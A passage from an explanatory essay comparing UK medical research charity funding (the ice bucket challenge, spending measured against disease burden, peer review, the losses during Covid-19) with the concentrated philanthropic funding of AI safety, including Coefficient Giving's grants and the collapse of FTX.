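The ice bucket challenge of 2014 drew far more people than any of these runs. People filmed themselves tipping iced water over their heads, posted the video, gave money and nominated friends to do the same. The challenge began among supporters of MND charities abroad. Two British volunteers, Paula and Robert Maguire, set up an online page to raise £500 for the MND Association, and donors gave more than £4m, according to the BBC's *Ice bucket challenge*.

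The MND Association received £7.25m in all from the ice bucket challenge, according to its *Ice Bucket Challenge* (2024). Nearly a million people gave in about three weeks, as Civil Society's *MND Association will spend £7m from ice bucket challenge on research* (2015) reported, so the average gift was about £7. Most of them had probably never heard of the charity a month before, and they hadn't told it how to use the money.

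The charity asked its members instead. About 2,000 replied, and 87% named research as a priority. The charity put £4.9m into research, £1.48m into care and support, £750,000 into raising awareness and £120,000 into volunteering. Some of the research money went to Project MinE, an international study that has collected DNA from more than 11,000 people and found 15 genetic profiles that raise the risk of MND. Another study helped confirm that a protein released by dying nerve cells can show how fast the disease is progressing, and researchers now measure it in drug trials.

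The challenge probably did more for the charity by making the disease known. One member with MND told the charity that explaining the illness usually meant half an hour of awkward conversation, but the last person they spoke to already knew about it from the challenge. The association's research portfolio, the total value of the grants it has running, grew from £8.2m in 2014 to £24.2m at the end of 2024 and £39.1m a year later. The £4.9m of 2014 can't directly account for that much growth, so later donors must have paid for most of it, though some may have first heard of MND that summer.

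In America, the ALS Association, named after the most common form of motor neurone disease, received $115m in two months. It increased its yearly research grants from $6m to about $19m, according to Nature (2017).

Other charities can't copy the success of the ice bucket challenge by planning a stunt of their own. The MND Association considers the challenge almost impossible to repeat and did not try to revive it for the tenth anniversary. People also used the challenge to support other causes. Donors gave to 247 charities through it in 2014, according to Civil Society's *Over £11m raised for MND Association and Macmillan from ice bucket challenge*. Young people revived it in 2025 for mental health.

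### Sympathy and need

If donors give because of rugby players and television characters, their gifts may not go to the diseases that do the most harm. The UK Clinical Research Collaboration compared research funding for each group of diseases with the harm those diseases do. It measured harm in disability-adjusted life years, which add the years people lose by dying early to the years they live with illness, weighted by its severity.

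The partnership ranked the groups by direct funding from charities and the state in 2022, and by their share of British ill health in 2019. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.664, which the partnership called relatively poor. A correlation of 1 would mean that the rankings were in the same order, and 0 that they were unrelated.

Cancer received 16.8% of the money and caused 17.6% of the burden, so its funding seemed about right. Heart disease, stroke and blood disorders together received 7.5% of the money and caused 13.1% of the burden. These percentages are not quite comparable, because the burden shares add up to 100% but the funding shares add up to only about 75%. The rest of the money went to work not assigned to any disease. This makes almost every disease look underfunded, so the third column of the table counts only money that funders assigned to a disease.

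| Disease group | Share of all direct funding | Share of disease-specific funding | Share of burden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer | 16.8% | 22% | 17.6% |
| Infections | 15.4% | 21% | 4.0% |
| Brain and nerves | 8.9% | 12% | 10.0% |
| Heart, stroke and blood | 7.5% | 10% | 13.1% |
| Mental health | 6.7% | 9% | 12.3% |
| Lungs and airways | 2.5% | 3% | 6.7% |
| Muscles, bones and joints | 2.1% | 3% | 7.5% |

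On the corrected figures, cancer receives more than its share of funding. Heart disease and stroke still receive less than theirs, though the gap is smaller. Infections receive the most funding relative to the harm they do in Britain, but they cause about 17% of the disease burden worldwide, and the 2019 figures predate Covid-19.

Comparisons of individual diseases depend heavily on the choice of measure. Researchers at the University of Oxford found that charities and the state spent £856m in 2012 on research into cancer, coronary heart disease, dementia and stroke, with 64% going to cancer. They also compared each disease's funding with the cost of its health and social care, and with the years of healthy life lost to it. The table gives their figures for care costs, while those for healthy life are calculated from their rounded totals. The last column shows UKRI's spending in 2024/25,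 from a written answer by the minister Kanishka Narayan recorded by Parallel Parliament.

| Disease | Research funding, 2012 | Per £10 of care costs | Per year of healthy life lost | UKRI alone, 2024/25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer | £544m | £1.08 | £190 | £199m |
| Coronary heart disease | £166m | 65p | £110 | £119m |
| Dementia | £90m | 8p | £225 | £88m |
| Stroke | £56m | 19p | £80 | £50m |

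Of dementia, stroke, heart disease and cancer, dementia gets the least research funding relative to the cost of care, because families and councils spend huge sums looking after people who have it. It gets the most relative to the years of healthy life lost, because most patients are old and have fewer years to lose. Stroke gets little on either measure, and heart disease gets less than cancer on both.

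More recent figures for dementia show a similar pattern. Gomez Magenti and Knapp (2025), in *Mapping Dementia Research in the UK*, found £131m of research funding active in 2024, against a yearly cost to the country of £42bn. That is about 3p of research funding for every £10 of cost. The £131m is a minimum because many grants in the state's database have no value recorded, and the £42bn is a broader measure of cost than Oxford's. For stroke, the Stroke Association puts research spending at £25 a year for each survivor, compared with £161 for each person living with cancer.

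The Oxford comparison also supports the complaint about donors. Cancer's share of state spending on the four diseases fell from 66% in 2008 to 46% in 2012, while dementia's rose from 9% to 21%. The charities' spending hardly changed. The researchers suggested that the public may see stroke and dementia as an inevitable part of old age, but they did not test this. Another possible reason is the cancer charities' long head start in fundraising. Ministers could ask the research councils to do more on dementia, but nobody could tell Cancer Research UK's donors to give to a different charity.

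UKRI's spending in 2024/25 was split much as the state's was in 2012, with 44% going to cancer. The amounts are less reliable than the split. Narayan put UKRI's cancer spending in 2022/23 at £234m, more than twice the direct funding that the UK Clinical Research Collaboration counted for 2022, so the ministry must have used a much wider definition.

MND appears to gain from sympathy. The MND Association alone spends more than £4,500 on research for each person who dies of the disease. The British Heart Foundation estimates that heart and circulatory diseases kill someone in the UK every three minutes, or about 175,000 people a year. Charities and the state together spent £191m on direct research into heart disease and stroke in 2022, about £1,100 for each death. Part of the difference is reasonable, because working out the genetics of a disease costs about the same whether it has 5,000 patients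 or 5 million. But the benefit of a cure depends on the number of patients, so a planner who cared only about years of healthy life would probably move money from MND to stroke.

### Two replies to the complaint

The best defence of the present pattern is that burden measures the damage a disease does, not how much the next pound of research would achieve. Scientists may have no promising idea for a common disease and several for a rare one. Partly for this reason, Chinnery, Bashevoy and colleagues (2018), in *National Institute for Health Research (NIHR) Health Technology Assessment (HTA) Programme*, advised funders not to tie their spending directly to burden.

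It is hard to argue, though, that cancer receives more because it offers better scientific opportunities. Chinnery and colleagues cite an American analysis covering fifty years, which found that more funding for heart disease and stroke was associated with a falling burden, but found no clear link for cancer or diabetes. This doesn't prove that heart research is the better investment, because smoking also declined.

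Scientific opportunities also depend partly on earlier funding, including gifts made out of sympathy. Only one clinical trial for MND was running in Britain in 2014. In 2022 Pietro Fratta of University College London, with money from the MND Association, discovered the importance of a protein that declines in 97% of patients. He later helped to found a company that raised more than $100m from investors to develop a gene therapy based on the discovery.

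The other reply is that state officials, who don't have to appeal to donors' emotions, rank diseases much as charities do. The UK Clinical Research Collaboration compared the rankings of charities, UKRI and other government funders and found correlations of 0.82 to 0.91. This is evidence against the idea that donors' preferences are wildly eccentric. But rankings ignore amounts, so cancer can be near the top of both lists even though it takes a far larger share of the charities' money than of the state's. The Collaboration also suggested that the rankings might be similar because of each field's capacity for research. If charities pay for most of the cancer laboratories, the scientists who work there will also win state grants.

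The state can correct for donors' preferences by spending more where they give less. The NIHR's Health Technology Assessment programme considers what other funders support. Chinnery and colleagues examined 363 projects that the programme received between 2011 and 2016, worth just under £400m. Cancer caused 19% of the disease burden and received 12% of the money, while heart disease caused 12% and received 9%. Mental health and infections received more than their share. Chinnery and colleagues thought the low spending on cancer and heart disease might reflect the large charities in those fields, and concluded that the programme neglected no disease. Spending less where charities are large is sensible for cancer, but it may go too far for heart disease if charities and the state together already spend less than the burden would justify.

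### How scientists choose the projects

Most gifts to Cancer Research UK are for cancer in general, so donors' sympathies can't explain how money is divided within cancer research. *Research funding for addressing tobacco-related disease* compared public and charitable funding with deaths from 2008 to 2012. Among diseases linked to smoking, lung cancer ranked third for deaths but twelfth for funding. Scientists and their institutions propose the projects and judge one another's proposals, so they contribute more to a gap like this than the public does.

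The AMRC (2016) requires its members to use expert review, either through written reports or a committee of outsiders, and most use both. Orthopaedic Research UK's *Expert review is the best way for health and medical research charities* lists the AMRC's current principles. Charities must replace reviewers regularly, consult a variety of experts, publish their names, and take account of advice from people outside the charity's staff and trustees. The principles don't require trustees to follow that advice, so the legal responsibility stays with the charity.

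Cancer Research UK's *Funding committees* lists five committees, which cover discovery research, early detection, prevention, clinical research and scientists' careers. Applications usually go through two review stages, which Cancer Research UK (2021) introduced. First, a panel of researchers who know the subject scores each proposal for quality and lists points for discussion, so that applicants can prepare. The committee then weighs the scores against the charity's strategy and the projects it already funds. A proposal with an excellent score can therefore lose to a slightly weaker one that fills a gap.

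The charity keeps some power at both stages. Its staff set the criteria for choosing panel members, and its Scientific Executive Board writes the strategy that the committees apply. In exceptional cases the board can also consider proposals that don't fit any committee. The charity can use these powers to correct for scientists' habits. For example, Cancer Research UK's Clinical Research Committee gives special attention to cancers with few good treatments, including those of the pancreas, liver and stomach.

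The people who know a subject best often know the applicants too. Cancer Research UK's *Conflicts of interest guidance* therefore bars reviewers from judging a proposal if they:

- work at the lead applicant's institution, or did so in the past year, even if the two have never met;
- have collaborated closely with the lead applicant in the past three years;
- have supervised the lead applicant, or worked under them, in the past five years;
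- are related to anyone on the application, or have a financial interest in it.

Even writing a letter of support for the project disqualifies a reviewer. Someone who leads an application can't judge any other proposal competing for the same money. The rules also apply to staff, including those of the charity's commercial arm, which might later profit from a discovery.

These rules are strict about personal ties but can't deal with shared opinions. Ten reviewers from ten universities may all have built their careers on the same theory of how tumours spread, and none would have a conflict of interest under the rules when judging a proposal that challenged it. Replacing reviewers regularly helps only if the new ones think differently. The British Heart Foundation's *Independent expert review guidelines* (2023) say that its committee members aren't necessarily specialists in an applicant's field.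 That may make them less attached to ideas popular in that field, but they also have to rely more on specialists' written reports.

A second funder can give applicants another chance, as the two cancer charities did before they merged. One team wanted to use a robot to test thousands of existing medicines on motor neurones, and first applied to a government scheme, which didn't have enough money. The MND Association paid £400,000 so that the project could start at once. Scientists working on a rare disease have few alternatives, and the charities may be financially fragile. MND Scotland reduced its staff from an average of 34 to 20 after running down its reserves for several years. It kept its research commitments with help from the MND Association, according to MND Scotland's *Interim Financial Update* (2026).

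### What restricted gifts and patients change

Donors can take back some control by attaching conditions to a gift. The MND Association (2025) announced that an Omaze prize draw that year had raised £4.1m for its network of research nurses, who help patients find and join drug trials. The network will cost £7.2m over five years. Entrants could win a £4m house, so some may have been thinking more about the prize than about the nurses or MND.

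The association had planned the network before Omaze chose it as a partner. If it would have paid for the nurses anyway, the gift freed £4.1m of its general funds for other work, and the condition changed very little. A restriction has more effect when the charity would not otherwise have funded the work, or when it has to add its own money, as Cancer Research UK did to match the ALBORADA Trust's fellowships. Most donors give too little to negotiate such terms.

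Cancer Research UK includes patient representatives among its reviewers. They can object if a trial would require too many hospital visits or measure something patients don't care about, but they are less likely to change the judgement of the science.

Patients can have more effect by helping to choose research questions before anyone applies for funding. The Stroke Association organised an exercise in which more than 1,400 patients, carers and professionals submitted and ranked questions. According to the charity, they produced almost 4,000, which the organisers reduced to two lists of ten. One list covers prevention and emergency treatment, and the other covers rehabilitation and long-term care.

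The lists came with no new money, however. The Stroke Association tells scientists who want to work on these questions that they may be able to apply to the state's Health Technology Assessment programme.

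## The pandemic: what happened when donations fell

Suppose each of a charity's million supporters has a 10% chance of stopping their donations in a given year, independently of the others. The charity will lose 10% of its supporters, give or take 0.1 percentage points, and can budget for that. The calculation fails if one event makes large numbers of people stop together, as the Covid-19 pandemic did in spring 2020.

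### What stopped and what carried on

Cancer Research UK had to close its 600 shops for long periods and cancel many of its mass events, including 380 Race for Life events, according to its *Beating cancer, now and in the future* (2021). Many of the shops' costs continued while they were shut, so trading went from a surplus of £10m to a loss of £24m, even with £11m of state support. Mass events had raised £48m the year before. Online replacements, such as Race for Life at Home, in which people covered 5km near where they lived, raised £15m.

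Some donors also turned to other causes. Medical research normally received 12% of charitable donations over six months but 7% in the first half of 2020, according to *Medical Research Charities Hardest Hit* by RAFT, a charity in the field. That was £174m less than expected. RAFT blamed the loss of events like the London Marathon and a shift of gifts towards the NHS and Covid-19. Donors who have never met can still change their giving at the same time if they follow the same news.

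The table shows Cancer Research UK's income before, during and after the worst of the pandemic. The later figures come from the Charity Commission's *Financial history*.

| Source of income | 2019/20 | 2020/21 | 2021/22 | 2022/23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legacies | £184m | £214m | £206m | £261m |
| Donations and events | £239m | £201m | £221m | £229m |
| Shops and other trading | £108m | £48m | £111m | £127m |
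| Royalties and grants | £118m | £98m | £108m | £93m |
| Investments, state support and other | £7m | £22m | £23m | £9m |
| Total | £656m | £582m | £668m | £719m |

Income fell by 11% in 2020/21. This was far less severe than what happened to some AI safety groups in 2022, when they lost a main donor in the collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX.

Legacies rose by 16%, partly because the courts service happened to clear much of its backlog of legacy notices that year. Houses and shares also held their value better than the charity had feared. Regular givers, companies and rich donors mostly kept giving, and some rich donors paid their pledges early. A walking challenge that the charity promoted on Facebook raised £20m, £17m more than the year before. Most of the fall in royalties came from the loss of the American patent on abiraterone, the prostate cancer drug, rather than from Covid-19.

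The lost income had also been the most expensive to raise. Cancer Research UK spent £26m less on fundraising in 2020/21, so its income outside trading was £454m after costs, £1m more than the year before. Including the shops' loss, it had £431m to spend, down 7% from £463m. Without £16m of state support, the fall would have been about 10%.

### The forecasts and the cuts

Charities had to decide what to cut before they knew how much income they would lose. In April 2020 Cancer Research UK expected its fundraising income to fall by 20–25%, and it cut £44m from its research spending for the year. It announced cuts of up to 10% to existing grants and institutes and about 20% to its centres, which bring together universities and hospitals in the same area (Cancer Research UK, 2020).

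By July 2020 Cancer Research UK feared that its income for the year would be 30% below plan and that it would lose £300m over three years. It had furloughed 60% of its staff under the state scheme that helped pay people who could not work, and it cut everyone's pay by 20% for four months. It also planned to cut a fifth of its posts. Chemistry World reported that the charity was preparing to reduce its annual research budget by £150m.

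In December Cancer Research UK cut another £45m. Over the whole year it committed £388m to research, 17% less than in 2019/20. The headline of UK Fundraising's *Cancer Research UK cuts research budget by half* (2020) makes the cut sound worse than it was, because "half" refers to what the charity was spending at that point compared with what it had planned.

Other charities expected even larger losses. *COVID-19*, the Association of Medical Research Charities' summary of its 2020 member survey, reports that members had lost an average of 38% of their fundraising income and furloughed an average of 34% of their staff. They had already cut or cancelled 18% of their spending on research in universities. They expected to spend 41% less on medical research over the next year, a shortfall of £310m, and to need about four and a half years to recover.

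The £310m was the midpoint of a range from £252m to £368m. It was also the minimum the AMRC wanted from the government, according to pharmaphorum's *Medical charities “slipping through cracks” of UK pandemic support*. An organisation asking for a rescue has little incentive to choose a low estimate, but the AMRC's members did have good reason to be frightened. The British Heart Foundation cut its funding for new research from around £100m to £50m in 2020/21.

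### How the forecasts turned out

Cancer Research UK's income recovered faster than the charity expected. In 2021 it lowered its forecast loss to £250m over three years (Cancer Research UK, *Charity ‘looks to the future with renewed optimism’*, 2021), and it did not expect income to return to its pre-pandemic level before 2022/23. Income passed that level in 2021/22, when it rose by £86m. About three-quarters of the increase came from trading, as the charity's shops reopened.

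The charity raised £1,969m over the three years, almost exactly what it would have raised if its income had stayed at £656m a year. It measured the loss against its earlier plans, which assumed some growth. For the loss to reach £250m, those plans would have had to average about £740m a year, slightly more than the charity has ever raised, so the true shortfall was almost certainly much smaller. However, prices rose by more than a tenth over the period, so even the £719m raised in 2022/23 was worth less than the £656m raised in 2019/20.

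The charity cut research by more than its loss of income required. It had £32m less to spend in 2020/21 but committed £80m less to research. It had overspent by £47m the year before and finished 2020/21 with a surplus of £11m. Its usable cash and investments barely changed, from £319m to £317m, and it did not expect to need the £150m of bank credit it had arranged.

The charity could have used some of its reserves to protect research, but this was much easier to see in 2021 than in April 2020, when nobody knew how long the shops would stay closed or whether a vaccine would work. A 30% fall in income would have cost it nearly £200m in a single year, more than half of its reserves. The reserves gave the charity time to avoid rushed decisions, as it says in its accounts, but it eventually cut scientists' funding and left the reserves intact.

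Across the sector, the outcome was closer to the forecast. DRWF reported that AMRC members other than Wellcome spent £920m on research in 2018/19 and £660m in 2020/21. The fall of £260m was near the bottom of the AMRC's forecast range. Spending fell by 28%, compared with the predicted 41%.

A charity that expects to lose money cuts its grants, which helps make its forecast of research spending come true. An accurate forecast of spending therefore doesn't prove that the AMRC's members were good at forecasting. Cancer Research UK's research spending fell even though its forecast of income was badly wrong.

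A longer-term forecast may have been too gloomy. The Institute for Public Policy Research, a think tank, predicted that medical research charities would spend £4.1bn less than expected by 2027, according to Times Higher Education's *Charity budget cuts ‘risk lost generation of medical researchers’* (2020). That is roughly £600m a year. Without adjusting for inflation, the AMRC's total, including Wellcome, was about £350m below its 2019 level in 2021 and about £300m below it in 2024. It passed the 2019 level only in 2025, when the AMRC reported £2.1bn. These shortfalls are not directly comparable with the forecast, which measured the loss against expected spending rather than the 2019 level.

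### What the government gave

The government's £750m rescue package for charities left out medical research, pharmaphorum reported. Cancer Research UK received £16m from schemes open to other employers and shops, nearly all of it furlough money. The charities wanted a larger scheme, a Life Sciences-Charity Partnership Fund through which the state would support their research for three years, according to European Pharmaceutical Review's *COVID-19 is threatening the UK’s medical research prowess, say charities*.

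In 2021 the government offered £20m to support early-career researchers, with £15m from the business department and £5m from the health department, according to the British Heart Foundation's *Government invests £20 million to support early career researchers*. The money went to 80 charities and paid for 450 researchers for one year, according to Research Professional News' *Government package will support 450 early career researchers*. It covered about 8% of the £260m fall in charities' research spending.

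A second round followed in 2023. According to the British Heart Foundation's *50 million for early career researchers*, the scheme was expected to support more than 1,200 people. The state's main response therefore came after the worst year and funded particular scientists instead of replacing the charities' lost income. The NIHR's £37m in 2026 has the same purpose, so support that began as an emergency measure has continued after the pandemic.

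### Why the charities' share fell between 2018 and 2022

Charities supplied 44% of direct funding for health research in 2018 and 36% in 2022. After inflation, their contribution fell by £208m, while UKRI's rose by £61m and the health departments' by £138m. The UK Clinical Research Collaboration describes the fall in charity funding as a "pandemic-related pinch", and UKRI also points to the effect of Covid-19 on charitable income.

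Other factors explain most of the £208m. The table breaks the sum down using the partnership's list of funders, with the 2018 figures in 2022 prices. Amounts for the smaller charities are approximate.

| Direct funding | 2018 | 2022 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wellcome | £565m | £451m | −£114m |
| Francis Crick Institute | £100m | £36m | −£64m |
| Cancer Research UK | £254m | £232m | −£21m |
| British Heart Foundation | £93m | £85m | −£8m |
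| Other charities in both counts | £182m | £143m | −£39m |
| Charities in only one count | £12m | £50m | +£38m |
| All charities | £1,205m | £997m | −£208m |

Wellcome accounts for 55% of the fall, and it does not raise money from the public. Its total for 2018 was unusually high. The value of its grants had grown by 31% in the four years to 2018/19, to £4.6bn, according to Wellcome's *Grant funding data 2018 to 2019*. The AMRC leaves Wellcome out when it tracks the sector because the timing of large awards and renewals makes the foundation's spending fluctuate.

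But timing may not explain all of Wellcome's fall. The partnership spreads most awards over their full length, which should smooth out a year with few new grants. A drop of a fifth suggests that Wellcome had less research running in Britain in 2022, or that more of its awards counted as indirect funding.

The Crick accounts for another 31% of the fall, but it lost little or no money. The partnership counted £100m of the institute's funding as direct in 2018, but only £36m in 2022, when it counted another £71m as indirect. Wellcome and the Crick together account for 85% of the fall, and shrinking donations did not cause either part.

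Inflation explains nearly all the rest for the two largest donor-funded charities. Before adjusting for inflation, Cancer Research UK's direct funding was £234m in 2018 and £232m in 2022, and the British Heart Foundation's fell by about £1m. Across all charities, inflation accounts for roughly £90m of the £208m fall, including about £43m of Wellcome's part.

The smaller charities suffered more. Those that took part in both years gave about 15% less in cash terms, or about a fifth less after inflation. The published total doesn't show this decline because it includes new participants, among them Barts Charity. A disease charity with one or two fundraising events has fewer ways to make up a loss than Cancer Research UK, which could rely on bequests from thousands of estates. But the group's total also depends on when a few charities make their largest grants, so the pandemic may not have caused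 the whole decline.

Excluding Wellcome and the Crick, charities supplied about 19.5% of direct funding in 2018 and 18% in 2022. The charity total depends heavily on Wellcome, an endowed foundation, and on how the partnership classifies the Crick, so the drop from 44% to 36% is poor evidence that mass giving failed.

The extra state money, which UKRI attributes to the response to Covid-19, kept the national total for direct funding almost level, but it did not replace what charities had been funding. A cancer laboratory that lost a charity grant could not use money set aside for studying a new virus, and cancer's share of direct funding fell by 2.1 percentage points between 2018 and 2022.

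The sharp fall the AMRC recorded in 2020/21 doesn't contradict these figures. By 2022 many charities had begun to recover, and research projects they had agreed to fund before the pandemic were still running.

### Signed grants and new scientists

Grants that last several years delay the effect of a fall in donations. Cancer Research UK's new commitments fell to £388m in 2020/21 and recovered to £443m the following year. Its spending on research already under way fell from £421m in 2020/21 to £388m in 2021/22, according to the charity's *2021/22 in review* (2022). Laboratories therefore received less in a year when the charity's income was already back above its pre-pandemic level.

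The delay protects scientists who already have grants. Scientia's *Association of Medical Research Charities* reports that many charities used their reserves to honour existing commitments. Cancer Research UK did trim its existing awards in April 2020, but it also saved money by making fewer new awards and postponing funding rounds. Somebody finishing a doctorate might have had to find another career, while a professor with three years left on a grant could wait for the next round.

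The AMRC found that 61% of charities had cut their support for early-career researchers, Chemistry World reported. It also surveyed 523 charity-funded scientists, half of whom said their funding would run out by the end of the following year. Two-fifths had considered leaving research, some for reasons other than the pandemic. Of those surveyed, 28% had considered leaving because of poor career prospects and 19% because of Brexit.

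No follow-up shows how many of those who considered leaving actually left. Charities paid the salaries of about 17,000 researchers in 2020 and more than 25,000 in 2024, so unless the AMRC changed how it counts, the workforce did not shrink for long. These totals don't show whether the scientists who lost their posts came back or other people took their places.

The pandemic also stopped research for reasons other than a lack of money. Members of the AMRC had to stop, pause or delay 70% of their clinical trials and studies, which kept an estimated 148,000 patients from taking part. Cancer Research UK's HALT trial was testing whether targeted radiotherapy alongside drugs could help people with advanced lung cancer live longer. Hospitals moved many of the trial's staff to Covid-19 work, and the laboratory that examined its biopsies closed. By 2021 the trial had recruited about half of the 110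 patients it needed, and the delay was going to make it more expensive. A guaranteed income would have covered the extra cost but could not have kept the trial running.

Government and charity spending on cancer research fell by 8% in 2020/21, from £699m to £644m, according to the National Cancer Research Institute. Cancer Research UK's new commitments fell by about twice that percentage. Total spending fell less, probably in part because cancer research also had state funders, whose budgets did not depend on charity shops and fundraising races.

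### Whether fewer people now give

Nicola Perrin, the AMRC's chief executive, told Chemistry World that the proportion of people giving to medical research fell from 25% in 2019 to 21% in 2021. If the population stayed about the same size, roughly one in six of these donors had stopped. Perrin said that donations had gone to other causes. The survey period ended before events had fully returned, so the figures can't show whether the donors came back.

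Cancer Research UK's accounts provide some more recent evidence, although they record the amount given, not the number of donors. Donations and event sponsorship, excluding legacies, raised £239m in 2019/20 and did not pass that level until 2024/25, when they raised £242m. Prices had risen by about a quarter by then, so in real terms the charity was still receiving about a fifth less from living supporters, companies and foundations.

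That could mean fewer donors, smaller gifts or both. It could also be partly due to the charity's decision to spend less on finding new regular givers. The change isn't visible in the record total income of 2024/25 because income from legacies was £103m higher than in 2019/20. If the charity now has fewer living supporters, its legacy income may not fall as a result for decades.

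## AI safety and its few large donors

Most of the philanthropic money for AI safety probably comes from one couple, Cari Tuna and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. They give mainly through Coefficient Giving, which supplied about 70% of the field's known philanthropic funding in 2025. Another very rich donor, Sam Bankman-Fried, began giving large sums in early 2022, but his money was gone by the end of that year.

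### The main funders

Coefficient Giving grew out of a partnership between GiveWell, which recommends cost-effective charities, and Good Ventures, the foundation that Moskovitz and Tuna started in 2011. It was called Open Philanthropy until 2025 and supports about a dozen causes, including AI. According to Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), it committed $168m to technical AI safety, security and building up the field in 2024 and $351m in 2025, and was on track to commit more than $1bn in 2026. In August 2026 it committed $352m, about as much as in all of 2025.

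Some of its grants are now very large. Resolution, a new organisation led by the researcher Geoffrey Irving, received $160m for work on alignment, which means making AI systems behave as intended. Redwood Research, a laboratory that studies how to control AI systems that may be working against their users, will get more than $70m over two years. Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, will get $68m over three years.

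Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, gives through the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which was set up in 2019 and is the best-known alternative to funding from Moskovitz, the field's largest donor. *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* lists $34.3m of grants, all from Tallinn. About 86% of the money went to AI, according to *SFF 2025 funding by cause area*. In 2026 the fund's main round grew to $63.1m. Tallinn gave $34.1m of this, and Moskovitz gave the other $29.0m, which accounts for all the growth.

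The table gives estimates from Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026). Manifund runs a website where donors fund projects in public, and it last updated these figures in November.

| Funder | 2025 | Share | Expected in 2026 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409m | 72% | $1,000m | 54% |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60m | 11% | $200m | 11% |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35m | 6% | $64m | 3% |
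| Macroscopic | $30m | 5% | $100m | 5% |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | $15m | 3% | $40m | 2% |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | 0% | $250m | 13% |
| Astralis Foundation | not published | – | $100m | 5% |
| Lightcone Commons | $0 | 0% | $45m | 2% |
| Schmidt Sciences and smaller funders | $17m | 3% | $53m | 3% |
| Total | $566m | | $1,852m | |

Longview Philanthropy mostly advises other rich donors on where to give. Macroscopic, a Swiss foundation, could give up to $100m in 2026, but that total also covers animal welfare and other causes. The Tactical Opportunities Fund pools money from several donors for urgent projects. Schmidt Sciences spends part of the fortune of Wendy Schmidt and Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google.

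### How concentrated the money is

Coefficient Giving's 72% share for 2025 changes little under other ways of counting. Its $409m includes $85m from a fund for catastrophic risks in general, and leaving that out lowers the share to 67%. Using Coefficient's own figure of $351m gives 69%. The total omits some donors. The Future of Life Institute, a charity that campaigns on the dangers of AI, lists $7m of grants for 2025, and Astralis gave out about $30m in its first 18 months. Adding all of this money would lower Coefficient's share to 68%.

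Moskovitz and Tuna's own share is lower than Coefficient Giving's, because Coefficient also directs other people's money. Its *2025 Letter from the CEO* reports more than $200m from donors other than Good Ventures that year, out of roughly $1bn for all its causes. If AI received the same mix of money as everything else, the couple supplied about $327m, or 58% of the field's philanthropic funding. Even if all the outside money had gone to AI, they would have supplied 37%.

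These estimates leave out the AI companies' own safety research, government spending, donors who don't publish their giving and most small gifts. They also count some money twice, because Coefficient gives to organisations that then make grants of their own. Trace, Manifund's database, records more than 800 funders since 2007, but Manifund warns that its totals for funders that don't report their giving are guesses.

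Charitable funding for cancer research in Britain is about as concentrated as funding for AI safety, with Cancer Research UK supplying 69% of what charities spent on projects in 2022. A scientist whose grant is rejected is in much the same position in either field. But Coefficient gets most of its money from one couple, while Cancer Research UK's largest publicly described gift is less than 2% of its yearly income, so Coefficient would lose much more of its funding if its main donors stopped giving.

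### The collapse of FTX

Sam Bankman-Fried founded FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange, and planned to give away his whole fortune, which was at one point worth more than $22bn. He belonged to effective altruism, a movement whose members try to do as much good as they can with their money and careers. In February 2022 his foundation launched the FTX Future Fund to improve humanity's long-term prospects. The fund planned to give at least $100m, and possibly as much as $1bn, in its first year, according to *Sam Bankman-Fried pledged billions to charity* (Kahn, 2022).

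By June the fund had made 262 grants and investments worth $132m. AI accounted for 76 of them but only $20m, less than the fund spent on preventing pandemics or on effective altruism. More than a hundred people each had a budget, from $100,000 to a few million dollars, for recommending grants to anyone they thought promising. The fund usually approved their choices within 72 hours. It also held a three-week open call, which drew more than 1,700 applications, and accepted 69. By September it had awarded $160m.

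FTX and its associates invested a much larger sum, $500m, in Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. *How FTX's Collapse Impacts AI* cites a *New York Times* count of more than $530m that they had given or promised to over 70 AI organisations, including this investment. The other $30m or so was less than a fifth of what Open Philanthropy would commit to AI safety in 2024, so FTX was never the field's main source of grants, though many people had made plans assuming it soon would be.

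FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022. The Future Fund's staff resigned and said they would probably be unable to honour many of their grants. Prosecutors accused Bankman-Fried of stealing billions of dollars from FTX's customers, and a jury convicted him in 2023.

A person familiar with the FTX Future Fund told Bloomberg News that about $90m of its promised grants would never be paid (*Sam Bankman-Fried's Red Flags Were Seen in All Corners of His Empire*). That is more than half of the $160m the fund had awarded by September, though it may have promised more in its last ten weeks.

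Korbinian Kettnaker had begun a doctorate in the philosophy of computer science at Cambridge that October, relying entirely on a promised grant of $158,000 for fees and living costs. The money had not come by November. Reuters' *Collapse of FTX deprives academics of grants, stokes fears of forced repayment* (2023) reported that the college gave Kettnaker until 31 January to find another funder, and that Kettnaker left the next day. ProPublica, an American news organisation, had received only the first part of a $5m grant from Bankman-Fried's family foundation, but it had other donors who could make up the loss, and it told its staff that it would carry on.

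Grantees who had already been paid might have to return the money. American bankruptcy law could allow FTX's new managers to reclaim payments made in the 90 days before the filing, Reuters reported, and they had two years to bring claims. In February 2023 they asked recipients to return money by the end of the month. One lawyer had heard from about a dozen people who had received between $100,000 and $2m. 1Day Sooner, which works on vaccines and pandemics, had already spent a $25,000 grant from one of the bankrupt companies. It left a later grant of $350,000 untouched.

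The biggest known repayment came from Effective Ventures, two linked charities that housed several effective altruist organisations, including the careers adviser 80,000 Hours. According to Effective Ventures' *EV updates*, they paid the bankrupt estate $26.8m, equal to everything they had received from FTX in 2022, including money received well before the last 90 days before the bankruptcy. Most smaller grantees never faced a claim in court. The American deadline for such claims passed in November 2024, according to *The FTX bankruptcy statute of limitations has expired*, although one grantee in New Zealand thought a six-year limit might apply there.

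Some organisations had avoided the trouble by refusing the money. Our World in Data, which publishes statistics on global problems, turned down $7.5m after checking the donor, and the research organisation MITRE declined $485,000. Neither has explained why. Ridge Barker, a lawyer quoted by Bloomberg News, argued that charities could hardly be expected to find a fraud that large pension and venture capital funds had missed. That is fair to the grantees, but it also means that careful checking is a weak defence for a field with few donors, which would be better protected by having more of them.

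### Who filled the gap

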